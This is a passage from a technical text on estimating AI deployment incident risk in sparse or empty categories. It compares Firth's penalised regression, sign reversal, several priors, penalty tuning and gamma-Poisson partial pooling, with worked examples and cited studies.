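With a single categorical predictor, the penalty has a simple form. The determinant is the product, over categories, of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of deployments and p the category's risk. Half its logarithm is therefore a constant plus

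½ log p + ½ log(1 − p)

for each category. This is exactly what half an incident and half a deployment without an incident would contribute to the log-likelihood. The analyst can get Firth's estimates by adding 0.5 to both counts and calculating odds ratios by hand.

| Category | Incidents, with the half | Non-incidents, with the half | Estimated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference category) | 20.5 | 9,980.5 | 0.205% | 1 |
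| B | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.98% | 4.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 5,000.5 | 0.010% | 0.049 |

The modified score equation gives the same answer. Each of B's 50 deployments has a leverage of 1/50, so the equation for B is −50p + (½ − p) = 0, and p is 0.5/51, or 0.98%. The first term comes from the real data and lowers the estimate, but it shrinks as p falls. The penalty term, ½ − p, raises the estimate and stays close to ½ when p is small. The two terms cancel when the expected number of incidents in the category is about 0.5, which means a risk of about 1% for 50 deployments and about 0.01% for 5,000.

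In a Poisson regression on categories, the penalty adds half an incident to each category but no exposure. In the earlier example, customer service had eight incidents in 4 million conversations, so its estimated rate becomes 8.5/4, or 2.1 per million. A new category with no incidents in 100,000 conversations gets 0.5/0.1, or 5 per million. The new category's estimated rate is more than twice that of customer service, even though its observed rate is lower.

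Kosmidis and Firth show that Firth's method shrinks the fitted risks towards 50%. The coefficients are therefore typically smaller than the maximum likelihood estimates, but they can be larger, so the common description of the method as shrinking effects towards zero is not always right. In the earlier comparison of medical advice with customer service, for example, six incidents in 100 deployments against eight in 400 gave an odds ratio of 3.13, and adding a half to each count of incidents and non-incidents raises it to 3.18.

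The same arithmetic applies to a published case that Gosho and colleagues describe. Among patients with a disturbed heart rhythm, blood clots occurred in 2 of the 5 with vascular disease and 12 of the 153 without it. The reported odds ratio was 7.83, which sparse-data bias had probably exaggerated, according to a letter to the journal. Adding the halves would not have fixed this, because it raises the odds ratio to 8.09.

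Adding a half to each count raises a small category's odds ratio because it increases a low count proportionally more than a high one. When incidents are rare, the odds ratio rises whenever the category has fewer incidents than the reference category, whether the ratio started below or above 1.

### Profile-likelihood intervals

An interval around B's estimate is less alarming than the estimate alone. The usual choice is the profile penalised likelihood interval, which the R package *logistf* computes. *Firth's Bias-Reduced Logistic Regression* (Heinze, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software fixes B's coefficient at a trial value, re-estimates all the other coefficients, and calculates how far the penalised log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The 95% interval contains every trial value for which twice this drop is no more than 3.84, the 95th percentile of the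 chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

| Category | Odds ratio | Profile interval | Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4.8 | 0.04 to 36 | 0.29 to 81 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.0004 to 0.35 | 0.003 to 0.8 |

On the log scale, the Wald intervals extend equally far in both directions, while the profile intervals extend further down than up because the data contain no incident that would rule out a very low risk. Heinze and colleagues recommend plotting the profile and using a Wald interval only if the curve is symmetric, which it isn't for either category.

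B's profile interval runs from much safer than A to much more dangerous, and the matching test gives a p-value of 0.38. The p-value for C is 0.0003. An analyst who reads the intervals would correctly conclude that C is safer than A and that B's risk relative to A is unknown. Problems arise when someone ranks the categories by their point estimates or enters 4.8 into a risk score.

In simulations of small data sets, Šinkovec and colleagues found that profile intervals contained the true effect about as often as they should, on average 95.5% of the time when a quarter of cases had the outcome and 96% when a tenth did. But Kosmidis and Firth warn that such intervals always fail when the true effect is extreme enough. If C's true odds ratio were 0.0001, for example, C would almost certainly have no incidents. The analyst would then get the interval in the table, which excludes the true value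 because its lower limit is 0.0004.

### When the sign reverses

Under the half-incident rule, a category with n deployments and no incidents has estimated odds of 0.5/(n + 0.5). The reference category, A, has estimated odds of 20.5/9,980.5. The empty category therefore looks riskier than A when n is below about 243.

| Deployments, no incidents | Expected incidents at A's rate | Firth odds ratio |
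|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 162 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 23 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 243 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.05 |

More generally, when incidents are rare, the sign of the estimated effect reverses if the category's expected number of incidents at the reference risk is below about one half. An analyst can check this before fitting a model by multiplying the category's number of deployments by the reference risk.

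Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, derived the same condition and showed how it affects research on war. One example uses repeated observations of pairs of countries. When at most one country in a pair had nuclear weapons, there were 62 wars and 454,752 observations without war. When both had them, there were no wars in 805 observations.

If nuclear pairs went to war at the same rate as the other pairs, we would expect 0.11 wars in those 805 observations, almost the same as in B. Adding the halves gives a risk of war of 0.014% for the other pairs and 0.062% for the nuclear pairs. War then looks about 4.5 times as likely between two nuclear powers, although the data contain no such war. Beiser-McGrath puts the ratio at six because he rounds the two risks first. The nuclear pairs would have needed more than 3,600 peaceful observations before Firth's estimate of their risk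 fell below that of the other pairs.

Beiser-McGrath also simulated 135 data sets with an empty cell. In one series, the exposed group always had 50 observations and no events, and the unexposed group always had 50 events, while the number of unexposed observations without an event increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Under the half-incident rule, this raises the odds ratio for the exposed group from 0.20 to 19.6. With 100,000 such observations, about 92% of the area under the profile likelihood was on the side of higher risk.

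The change in the data should have made an analyst less certain. If the exposed group had the same risk as the unexposed group, we would expect 2.4 events in it in the smaller data set, so seeing none is some evidence of safety. In the larger data set we would expect 0.025, so seeing none is almost no evidence. Independent Cauchy priors, which are centred on no effect, gave a better result because the estimate moved towards zero without crossing it.

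The most worrying result concerns economic sanctions and war. Out of 368,539 observations of pairs of countries between 1951 and 1999, sanctions began in 26, none of which involved a war. The other observations included 32 wars, and at that rate we would expect 0.002 wars in 26 cases. Firth's method gave a coefficient of 5.37 for the start of sanctions, with an interval from 0.52 to 7.37. This is an odds ratio of about 214, and because the interval excludes zero, the usual standard would lead us to conclude that sanctions significantly raise the risk of war. With a Cauchy prior and full Bayesian estimation, the coefficient was −0.1 and the interval ran from −4.9 to 4.32, which fairly reflects that we can learn almost nothing about the effect from these 26 cases.

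When Beiser-McGrath added control variables, the Firth coefficient was still large and positive at 4.07, but it was no longer significant at the 5% level (interval from −2.69 to 4.94).

So the intervals, which gave a reasonable picture of B, can mislead when there is even less data. The same thing happens in the AI example if a category contains a single deployment that had no incident. Compared with A, its odds ratio is 162 and the p-value is 0.047, so that deployment would count as significant evidence that the category is more dangerous than A.

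Beiser-McGrath attributes the reversal to how the Jeffreys prior on the coefficient depends on the intercept. When the reference risk is very low, the prior gives more weight to a large positive coefficient than to an equally large negative one, because the positive one brings the other category's risk closer to 50%. At A's risk, an odds ratio of 20 has about 19 times the prior density of an odds ratio of 1/20. Fifty deployments provide too little data to outweigh this difference, so the estimate can't favour B.

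### Unbiased on average?

One bad estimate proves little against Firth's method. Being unbiased means being right on average over repeated samples, and even an unbiased method will give a misleading answer in some of them. In this case, we can calculate the average.

In the earlier case where B's true risk equals A's, if A's 20 incidents are treated as fixed, Firth's odds ratio is 4.8 when B has no incidents, 14.8 when it has one and 25 when it has two. Every possible sample gives an estimate well above 1, so the average estimate is also well above 1.

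The average error depends on how many incidents we expect in the category. The table shows this error for 50 deployments at different true risks, first on the log scale and then as the factor by which the method overstates the odds.

| Expected incidents in the category | Average error in the log odds | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

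The correction works well with two expected incidents, even though such a category would still be empty in about 13% of samples. It is tolerable with one. With a tenth of an expected incident, it replaces an infinite error in one direction with a large error in the other. The reply therefore holds for moderately sparse categories but not for B.

This probably explains much of the disagreement between simulation studies. Šinkovec and colleagues found Firth's estimates almost unbiased in many settings, but even their smallest samples had about 16 observations in the rarer exposure group. At their lowest event rate, 10%, that group would have 1.6 expected events, about three times the reversal threshold. They did find severe bias towards zero when a strong effect coincided with a small sample. This fits the table, because a strong effect leaves very few expected events in the lower-risk group.

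Gosho and colleagues called the bias of Firth's odds ratios considerable. In their sparsest standard setting, about five of 100 participants were exposed and about five had the event, so we would expect only 0.25 events among the exposed if exposure had no effect. They note that Firth's estimate can fall outside the range between no effect and the maximum likelihood estimate, as it does for B. Some of the bias they found may come from the scale, because an unbiased estimate of the log odds ratio overestimates the odds ratio on average when converted.

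A finite estimate is still worth having, as the early bird data in Šinkovec and colleagues' study show. None of the first 17 seed-eating birds had intestinal parasites, but two of 30 did once the researchers had collected more data. Adding half to the early counts of infected and uninfected birds gives a risk of 2.8%, which is lower than the later 6.7% but closer to it than zero is.

### Is 50% a sensible place to shrink towards?

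The other defence is that the reversal is not a fault in the mathematics or the software. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the method pulls risks towards 50%, but it isn't guaranteed to pull odds ratios towards 1. Here, A's estimated risk rises from 0.200% to 0.205%, and B's rises from 0% to 0.98%. B's estimate moves much further because the method adds one imaginary deployment to each category, and B has only 50 real ones while A has 10,000.

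This result depends on a prior that almost nobody would choose for AI incidents. With a single categorical predictor, the Jeffreys prior for each category's risk is symmetric around 50% and densest near 0% and 100%. It puts a 97% probability on B's risk exceeding 0.2%, and 50 deployments without an incident lower that only to 65%.

Beiser-McGrath accepts that a researcher might believe an event would eventually occur in the empty cell, but wants the researcher to defend that belief openly as a choice of prior. For AI deployments, it is a poor defence of B's odds ratio of 4.8 to argue that a barely tested category should look dangerous until it has a record, because the figure depends on how finely the analyst divides the categories. If the analyst splits B into five categories of ten deployments each, each gets an odds ratio of 23, even though the systems are the same. The upper limit on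 B's risk, 5.8%, is a better basis for caution because it doesn't imply that B is probably worse than A.

A weaker penalty lowers the threshold for reversal but doesn't remove it. Kosmidis and Firth prove that the estimates are finite for any positive multiple of log |I(β)|, not just one half, and they cite a proposal to use about 0.1. Using 0.1 adds a tenth of an incident and a tenth of a non-incident to each category, and B's odds ratio becomes 0.99. The sign now reverses when the expected count is below about 0.1, so a category with 40 deployments would still look riskier than A.

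FLAC, a modification by Puhr and colleagues, deals with the cause more directly. They designed it to correct the upward bias in predicted risks, but it also affects the sign of the estimated effect. The analyst adds a predictor that marks each observation as real or imaginary. The imaginary observations can then have their own overall risk of 50%, and they no longer raise the baseline risk in B more than in A. Instead, they contribute a comparison in which all the categories are equally risky. When fitted to A, B and C together, FLAC gives an odds ratio of about 0.16 for B and 0.034 for C. B's estimate now lies between the maximum likelihood value of 0 and the no-effect value of 1, but it depends heavily on whether the model includes C. With only A and B, it is about 0.61, although the data on those two categories are the same.

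## Priors placed directly on each effect

Firth's penalty pulls every category's risk towards 50%, which is why B's odds ratio comes out at 4.8. An analyst can instead put a prior on the odds ratio itself, centred on 1. Fifty deployments without an incident then can't make B look more dangerous than A, because neither the prior nor the data pushes the odds ratio above 1. But the analyst has to choose the prior's width, and B's estimate depends almost entirely on that choice.

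Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior to give the posterior, the distribution of plausible values after seeing the data. On the log scale this becomes a sum:

log posterior = log-likelihood + log prior + constant.

A prior is therefore a penalty in the same sense as Firth's. Penalised regression software reports the posterior mode, the value at the peak of the posterior.

### Three priors and their widths

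Writing b for a category's log odds ratio, the three usual choices are:

| Prior on b | Log density, up to a constant | Central 95% of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | −b²/2 | 0.14 to 7.1 |
| log-F(1,1) | b/2 − log(1 + eᵇ) | 1/648 to 648 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | −log(1 + b²/6.25) | 1/(6 × 10¹³) to 6 × 10¹³ |

The normal prior penalises the square of the coefficient, so each further step away from zero adds a larger penalty than the last. Ridge regression subtracts (λ/2)b² from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to using a normal prior with variance 1/λ.

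Greenland and Mansournia (2015), in *Penalization, bias reduction, and default priors*, proposed the log-F(1,1) prior as a default. The analyst can apply it by adding two imaginary records, one with an incident and one without, each with a weight of one half. In the method Greenland and colleagues describe, the category's indicator is 1 in both records, and every other variable is 0, including the constant that carries the intercept. Because the constant is 0, the pair has no baseline risk, unlike Firth's imaginary deployments, and it pulls B's odds ratio towards 1. Increasing the weights strengthens the prior. With weights of 1 it becomes log-F(2,2), whose 95% range for the odds ratio is 1/39 to 39, and with weights of 4.5 the range is 1/4 to 4. As *Performance of Firth- and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* explains, log-F(m,m) adds exactly m observations, so the default adds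 one.

Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) started from nearly the same curve in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*. They reasoned that a predictor rarely changes the log odds by more than 5, which would move a risk from 1% to about 60% or from 50% to 99%. The likelihood from half a success and half a failure in a single trial falls mostly within this limit. Its formula is the log-F(1,1) density, and a bell-shaped curve with a scale of 2.5 approximates it well. They then switched to a Cauchy distribution with that scale because its longer tails allow an occasional very large effect.

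The Cauchy prior has very long tails. Half of its probability lies between odds ratios of 1/12 and 12, but about 30% lies above 148 or below 1/148, which is a change of more than 5 in the log odds.

### What happens to B and C

The table gives the posterior mode for each category, from the same two separate regressions as before. A is the reference category, the indicator is 1 for the empty category and 0 for A, and the intercept has a flat prior. The intervals contain the central 95% of the posterior.

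| Prior | B: odds ratio | B: 95% interval | C: odds ratio | C: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.91 | 0.13 to 5.3 | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| log-F(1,1) | 0.74 | 0.0008 to 10 | 0.047 | 0.00005 to 0.25 |
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 0.78 | 10⁻²⁰ to 9 | 0.039 | 10⁻⁵⁶ to 0.20 |

Under the log-F prior, the peak for B is where the downward pull of the data equals the upward pull of the prior. The data's pull is the expected number of incidents in B, about 0.1 times the odds ratio (OR). The prior's pull is ½ minus OR/(1 + OR). The two are equal, at about 0.074, when OR is 0.74.

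Under the normal prior, B's interval is 0.14 to 7.1 before any data and 0.13 to 5.3 after, so the fifty deployments barely change it. Under the two wider priors, the deployments lower the upper limit a great deal, from 648 to 10 for log-F, because if B's odds were hundreds of times A's, fifty deployments would have produced incidents. The lower limits come from the prior, since B's likelihood hardly changes once the odds ratio is below about 0.1.

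A vaguer prior can be less cautious, because an analyst could make B look safer by choosing one. All three priors start with a 50% probability that B is safer than A. After the data, the probability is 55% under the normal prior, 67% under log-F and 72% under the Cauchy. The vaguer priors put more weight on very large odds ratios, and when the data rule those out, much of that weight moves to odds ratios at which B is safer.

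For C, every prior gives a probability above 99.9% that the risk is lower than A's, but the estimates of how much lower differ about eightyfold. The posterior median odds ratio is 0.17 under the normal prior, 0.02 under log-F and 0.002 under the Cauchy. The upper limits agree much better, from 0.20 to 0.53, because C's data contain evidence against a risk close to A's. The medians differ so much because the data contain no evidence that separates a very low risk from an even lower one.

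Beiser-McGrath's software probably used a normal prior in his sanctions example, which would explain why his interval lacks the extreme lower limit expected under a Cauchy prior. The interval stopped at −4.9 on the log scale, and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 has 95% limits of ±4.9. With a Cauchy prior and 26 observations, the lower limit would be below −35.

### Changing the prior on purpose

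A prior sensitivity analysis repeats the fit under other priors that a reasonable person might hold. Here the analyst varies the standard deviation of the normal prior, then centres it on an odds ratio of 3, as someone pessimistic about new deployments might.

| Normal prior | B: odds ratio | C: odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Centre 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
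| Centre 1, standard deviation 2.5 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Centre 1, standard deviation 5 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Centre 3, standard deviation 1 | 2.4 | 0.27 |

The pessimist concludes that B is more dangerous than A, but still concludes that C is safer. Checking whether an effect keeps its direction under an opposing prior is the clearest test of whether that direction comes from the data.

B's odds ratio also moves towards zero as the prior widens, because a very wide prior is close to no prior and the maximum likelihood estimate is zero. So the wider prior again gives the more extreme estimate, even though it looks more cautious.

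Some measures of a prior's strength would not show this. *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance* (2014) tested the Cauchy prior in a logistic regression for lupus with 55 cases and found it worth about two to six data points, no more than a tenth of the information in the data. That describes the prior's strength fairly when the data can estimate the effect. B also has about fifty data points, but they contain almost no information about its odds ratio, so a prior worth one observation is enough to outweigh them.

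The same check is useful when the maximum likelihood estimate is finite. For the childhood leukaemia study with an ordinary odds ratio of 57, Greenland and colleagues obtained 30.3 with Firth's method, 22.2 with log-F(1,1), 11.6 with log-F(2,2) and 2.4 with the prior whose range is 1/4 to 4. With only four cases and twenty controls, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of penalty. Greenland and colleagues recommend refitting any sparse model with a mild penalty and treating a large change as a warning about the original estimate.

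### The reference category and the units

Unlike Firth's penalty, these priors give answers that depend on the reference category once there are three or more categories. If A, B and C go into one regression with a normal prior of standard deviation 1 on each coefficient, the odds ratio for B relative to A is:

- 0.92 with A as the reference category,
- 0.33 with B as the reference category,
- 0.18 with C as the reference category.

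All three fits use the same deployments and incidents. With C as the reference, the prior pulls the estimates for A and B towards C's. A's 20 incidents move its estimate away again, but B has no incidents, so its estimate stays close to C's low incident rate. This is another reason to choose a reference category with plenty of incidents, and to choose it before fitting. Partial pooling, which pulls categories towards a shared average, doesn't need a reference category.

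Leaving out the intercept and giving every category its own coefficient is worse. Beiser-McGrath warns that the sign can then reverse even under independent priors centred on zero. With log-F(1,1) priors, this happens because the coding makes them equivalent to Firth's penalty, which returns B's odds ratio to 4.8. Gosho and colleagues explain that a log-F(1,1) prior on a category's log odds is the same as a Beta(½, ½) prior on its risk, the Jeffreys prior for a single category.

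The strength of a prior also depends on the input's units. The same prior is far weaker, in practice, on the effect of one more user than on the effect of a million more users. Gelman and colleagues therefore shift every numerical input to a mean of 0 and rescale it to a standard deviation of 0.5. They also shift yes-or-no inputs to a mean of 0 but keep the two values 1 apart, so the coefficient is still a log odds ratio.

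Many ridge regression programs rescale every predictor to a standard deviation of 1, which nearly removes the prior's effect for the rarest categories, where it is needed most. B makes up 50 of 10,050 deployments, so its indicator has a standard deviation of 0.07. A prior range of 1/4 to 4 for the rescaled coefficient becomes about 1 in 360 million to 360 million for B's actual odds ratio. For C, which makes up a third of its data set, the same setting gives 1/19 to 19.

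Centring also helps in models with interactions, such as sector by autonomy. Gelman and colleagues note that the product of two centred yes-or-no inputs varies less than either input, so the same prior on its coefficient restricts an interaction more tightly than a main effect. Empty cells are most common among interactions, so the extra restriction applies where there is least data.

In Poisson regression, the priors go on the log rate ratios and the offset is unchanged. Joshi and colleagues specify a normal prior by its 95% range. For example, a range of 1/1,000 to 1,000 for the rate ratio gives a standard deviation of log(1,000)/1.96, or 3.52, on the log scale. They approximate the prior by adding one imaginary row of data per coefficient, so ordinary software can fit the model.

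### Should the intercept have a prior?

The intercept sets the reference category's risk, and no value of it corresponds to "no effect". Its meaning also changes with the coding of the predictors. Greenland and Mansournia recommend a flat prior on the intercept for these reasons, according to *Default Priors for the Intercept Parameter in Logistic Regressions* (Boonstra, Barbaro and Sen, 2018). A flat prior also keeps the average predicted risk equal to the observed rate. Gelman and colleagues use a Cauchy prior with a scale of 10, which Boonstra and colleagues describe as practically flat.

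Boonstra and colleagues argue for a tighter prior on the intercept. Under complete separation, the likelihood keeps rising as the intercept and the coefficients grow together, so restraining the intercept also restrains the coefficients. In their simulations, mild shrinkage of the intercept gave more precise coefficients when the data were nearly separated, and it mattered more when the coefficients had only a weak prior.

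None of this affects B and C much, because A's 20 incidents determine the intercept. With Gelman and colleagues' full recipe, including centring, the odds ratio for B is still 0.78 and the one for C rises from 0.039 to 0.043. This would matter if the analyst fitted a separate model to a group of deployments with no incidents, because a flat prior would then leave the intercept at minus infinity.

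### Posterior means that do not exist

Bayesian software usually draws samples from the posterior and reports their average. Under a Cauchy prior, that average may be meaningless because the posterior mean may not exist. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* that when the intercept and all the coefficients have independent Cauchy priors, the posterior mean of a coefficient exists if and only if its predictor is not a "solitary separator". A solitary separator is a predictor that separates the outcomes by itself, with zero as the dividing line.

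A category with no incidents, coded 1 for deployments in it and 0 for all others, always meets that definition because every deployment with an incident has the value 0. As b goes to minus infinity, the likelihood levels off at a positive value, so the posterior falls only as fast as the Cauchy prior and, like the prior, has no mean.

Centring removes the problem in theory, because A's deployments then have a value slightly below zero and zero no longer divides the outcomes. For b to go towards minus infinity, the intercept must also move, and the intercept's prior penalises that movement. (With a flat prior on the intercept, centring doesn't help.) But for B the intercept moves by only 0.005 for each unit of b, so its prior has little effect until b is somewhere near −1,000. The mean therefore exists, but it is determined by values of b that nobody believes.

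Ghosh and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real data. They used 80 heart scans to predict a cardiologist's diagnosis from 22 yes-or-no features, two of which occurred in only one diagnostic group. After centring, the posterior means of those two coefficients were 10.0 and 5.6 under Cauchy priors, but 2.7 and 1.4 under normal priors with the same scale. A coefficient of 10 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 22,000. On 187 further scans, the normal priors misclassified 25.1% and the Cauchy priors 27.3%, a difference of about four scans, which is only weak evidence about prediction. In a data set without separation, the choice of prior made practically no difference.

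For a full Bayesian analysis of separated data, Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors, or a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom for somewhat longer tails. They still accept the Cauchy prior when only the posterior mode is needed. For B and C, the Cauchy prior gives modes close to the log-F modes but absurd lower limits, which supports this advice.

### The dispute over defaults

Gelman and colleagues wanted a prior that people could use without thinking about each coefficient, because few people consider each one in routine work. In the 1964 American election survey, no black respondent supported Barry Goldwater, so maximum likelihood failed for a standard model of voting in that year, though it worked in the others. In a model for filling in missing data on homeless people with HIV, maximum likelihood estimated one coefficient as −21 with a standard error of 889. The Cauchy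 prior changed the estimate to −6.7 with a standard error of 1.2.

Gelman and colleagues also tested priors on 45 public data sets, fitting each model to four fifths of the data and predicting the rest. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.75 predicted best on average, while maximum likelihood and the Jeffreys prior both did badly. They nevertheless recommended a scale of 2.5, on the principle that a default prior should contain less information than the analyst has. The test is of limited use for AI incidents because the outcome occurred in at least 13% of cases in every data set. The principle also works poorly for an empty category, where a less informative prior gives a more extreme estimate.

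Greenland and Mansournia preferred log-F(1,1) as a default because they found it simpler to apply and interpret. An analyst can describe it as one imaginary observation, add it in any program that accepts weights, and change its strength by changing the weight. A Cauchy prior can't be translated exactly into data this way. Greenland had already pointed out, in comments on Gelman's (2008) blog post about the Cauchy proposal, that a log-F prior with fewer degrees of freedom has heavier tails, so an analyst who wants heavier tails could use one with less computation than a Cauchy prior requires.

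Critics of the Jeffreys prior object that nobody chose its assumptions. Greenland and colleagues write that Firth's method imposes implausible background assumptions on the coefficients and can leave unacceptably large bias in ratio estimates. Gelman (2014) also objects to the Jeffreys prior because it changes every time the analyst adds a predictor, which makes it hard to see as a general default. In the same post, he concedes that the Cauchy prior with scale 2.5 is too weak in general and says Greenland persuaded him that prior information is often much stronger than the data. They still disagree mostly about the intercept, which Gelman is reluctant to leave without a prior because subsets of data sometimes contain only one outcome.

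The political scientist Carlisle Rainey raised a more basic objection in 2016. He argued that any default prior for separated data builds in assumptions about prior knowledge that may not suit the case, so researchers have to justify their prior and show how the results change under others. Beiser-McGrath takes up this objection, and it seems right for empty categories. The likelihood is nearly flat along the direction of separation, so the posterior there takes its shape from the prior. A default can be a sensible starting point for the dozens of coefficients that the data can estimate, but it can't settle the estimate for B, because getting 0.78 from the software's default is no reason to believe anything about B's deployments.

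Gelman and colleagues anticipated a related worry, that a method which always returns an answer hides when the data could not determine one. B supports this worry. Their reply, which C supports, is that the analyst can always fit maximum likelihood as well, and that separation is information that dropping the predictor would waste.

### Letting the data choose the penalty

Ridge regression programs commonly use cross-validation to choose the strength of the prior from the data. They leave out some observations, predict them from the rest, and keep the value of λ that predicts best. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) uses two invented data sets of 100 people to show why this goes wrong.

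In one data set, none of the 20 people without a certain characteristic has the event, and 9 of the 80 people with it do. When any one of the 20 is left out, the unpenalised model correctly predicts a risk of zero for that person. Shrinkage can only make those predictions worse, so cross-validation picks the smallest available λ and the coefficient is 13.9, an odds ratio of about a million. In the other data set, one of the 20 has the event. When that person is left out, the model again predicts zero, which is now badly wrong, so cross-validation picks the largest λ and the coefficient is 0.06, practically no effect. A normal prior fixed in advance, with a range of 1/4 to 4 for the odds ratio, gave coefficients of 1.54 and 0.65. When Šinkovec and colleagues generated 500 such data sets, cross-validation chose the smallest available λ in 42% of them and the largest in 38%.

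Their main simulation had 88 settings with 1,000 data sets each. Samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 observations, with 2, 5 or 10 real predictors, sometimes five additional irrelevant ones, and events in 10% or 25% of cases. Up to 85% of the data sets in a setting showed separation. They calculated the best λ for each data set using the true values, which a real analyst would not know. The tuned λ was mostly negatively correlated with this best λ, so tuning tended to shrink estimates least where more shrinkage would have helped most. Errors in the tuned coefficients were sometimes enormous and did not reliably fall as samples grew. The fixed prior of 1/4 to 4 had small errors throughout and clearly beat Firth's method. A weaker fixed prior, 1/16 to 16, was generally somewhat worse than Firth's method but performed better in the sparsest data.

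The true effects in these simulations lay well inside the fixed prior's range, which favored that prior. A category a thousand times safer than the reference would have been a harder test. Tuning also predicted better than the fixed prior when the models contained irrelevant predictors. The case against choosing λ from sparse data is still strong, because it doesn't depend on the fixed prior being good.

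Tuning λ can also make intervals unreliable. In *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) ran 27 settings with 1,000 data sets each and checked how often 95% intervals contained the true effect of a predictor that often caused separation. In some settings, the figure fell as low as 27% when they tuned λ by cross-validation and 19% when they used Akaike's information criterion, another common method. The intervals ignored the uncertainty in λ. They also devised a criterion that always produces some shrinkage, and its intervals contained the true effect between 90% and 99% of the time. But this criterion uses Firth's estimate as its guess at the true effect, which is a poor guess for B.

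### Choosing and reporting a prior

For a model of AI incidents with empty categories, the following order of work keeps the prior visible.

1. Choose the reference category and the coding before looking at the incident counts by category. Use a large category that is likely to have many incidents, and keep each category's indicator at 0 and 1, or centred with a gap of 1.
2. For each effect, write down a range of odds ratios that would be surprising to leave, and the reason for it. For a normal prior centred on 1, divide the logarithm of the upper end by 1.96 to get the standard deviation. A range of 1/10 to 10 gives 1.17.
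3. Translate the range into risks. With A's risk at 0.2%, an odds ratio of 10 means about 2%, and 648 means a risk above 50%. If nobody would believe the upper figure, the prior is too wide.
4. Fit the model with the intercept unpenalised, or with a very weak prior on it. Give an interval, and say whether the estimate is a mode or a median. Avoid posterior means under Cauchy priors.
5. Refit with half and double the standard deviation, and with the centre moved to the other side of 1. If the direction changes, report that the data do not determine it.
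6. Print the prior next to the result. *A Feasibility Study to Increase Chronic Hepatitis C Virus RNA Testing*, which surveyed users of homeless services in Amsterdam and expected few infections, gives the prior and posterior odds ratio for every risk factor, because readers can't interpret one without the other.

Under the normal prior with standard deviation 1, the entry for B would list 50 deployments, no incidents, 0.1 incidents expected at A's rate, a prior range of 0.14 to 7.1 and a posterior range of 0.13 to 5.3. The entry for C would list 5,000 deployments, no incidents, 10 expected at A's rate, the same prior range and a posterior range of 0.04 to 0.53.

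## Borrowing information from other deployment categories

In the entries for B and C, the analyst chose the prior's centre and width. An analyst with records on many categories can estimate both from those records. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between estimating each category separately and giving them all the same estimate. It leaves the analyst less to choose, but it assumes that the categories' risks come from a common distribution, which may well be untrue for a new kind of AI system.

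### The gamma-Poisson model

The simplest version works with counts and exposure. The number of incidents in a category follows a Poisson distribution, whose mean is the category's rate times its exposure. The rates vary from category to category according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers with mean a/b and standard deviation √a/b. The posterior mean rate for a category is then

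(a + incidents) / (b + exposure).

a acts as a number of imaginary incidents and b as an amount of imaginary exposure. If the rates across a large set of categories have a mean of 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.2%, then a = 1 and b = 500.

| Category | Deployments | Incidents | Own rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 21/10,500 = 0.2% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1/550 = 0.18% |
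| C | 5,000 | 0 | 0% | 1/5,500 = 0.018% |

The pooled rate is also a weighted average of the category's own rate and the overall mean. The weight on the category's own rate is exposure/(b + exposure), which is 9% for B and 91% for C. *Rgbp* (2016), a paper on software for these models, points out that the estimate moves more than halfway to the mean whenever the imaginary exposure, b, exceeds the real exposure.

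B's 95% upper limit was 5.8% on its own data and is 0.54% under the pooled model. B has the same fifty deployments in both cases, so the tenfold reduction comes entirely from assuming that B resembles the other categories. C's limit hardly changes, from 0.06% to 0.054%.

Firth's penalty in a Poisson regression on categories gives the same answer as this formula with a = ½ and b = 0. When b is positive and a/b is the average rate, an empty category's estimate falls below the average, but it can exceed the rate of an unusually safe reference category. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026), which applies the model to airline routes, notes that an estimate stays above zero unless the fitted distribution collapses to zero.

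An analyst can estimate a and b by finding the values that make the counts in all categories most probable. Leaving out the categories with no incidents would make the estimated average too high. The estimated spread matters a good deal, as the next table shows for three distributions with the same mean of 0.2%.

| Standard deviation of the rates | a | b | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the mean | 0.25 | 125 | 0.14% | 0.005% |
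| Equal to the mean | 1 | 500 | 0.18% | 0.018% |
| Half the mean | 4 | 2,000 | 0.20% | 0.057% |

B's estimate stays near the average throughout, while C's varies about twelvefold. As with the fixed priors, C's data do not establish how low its rate is, so the fitted spread determines the estimate.

Drug regulators face a problem similar to estimating AI incident risk, since they collect reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. According to *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025), analysts widely use a gamma-Poisson model for these reports, with a mixture of two gamma distributions fitted to all pairs of drugs and side effects. The model produces a relative reporting rate, which can flag pairs reported unusually often but isn't a risk per patient.

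### The regression form

To include other predictors, the analyst can write the model as a Poisson regression:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + α + β·x + u, with u ~ Normal(0, σ²).

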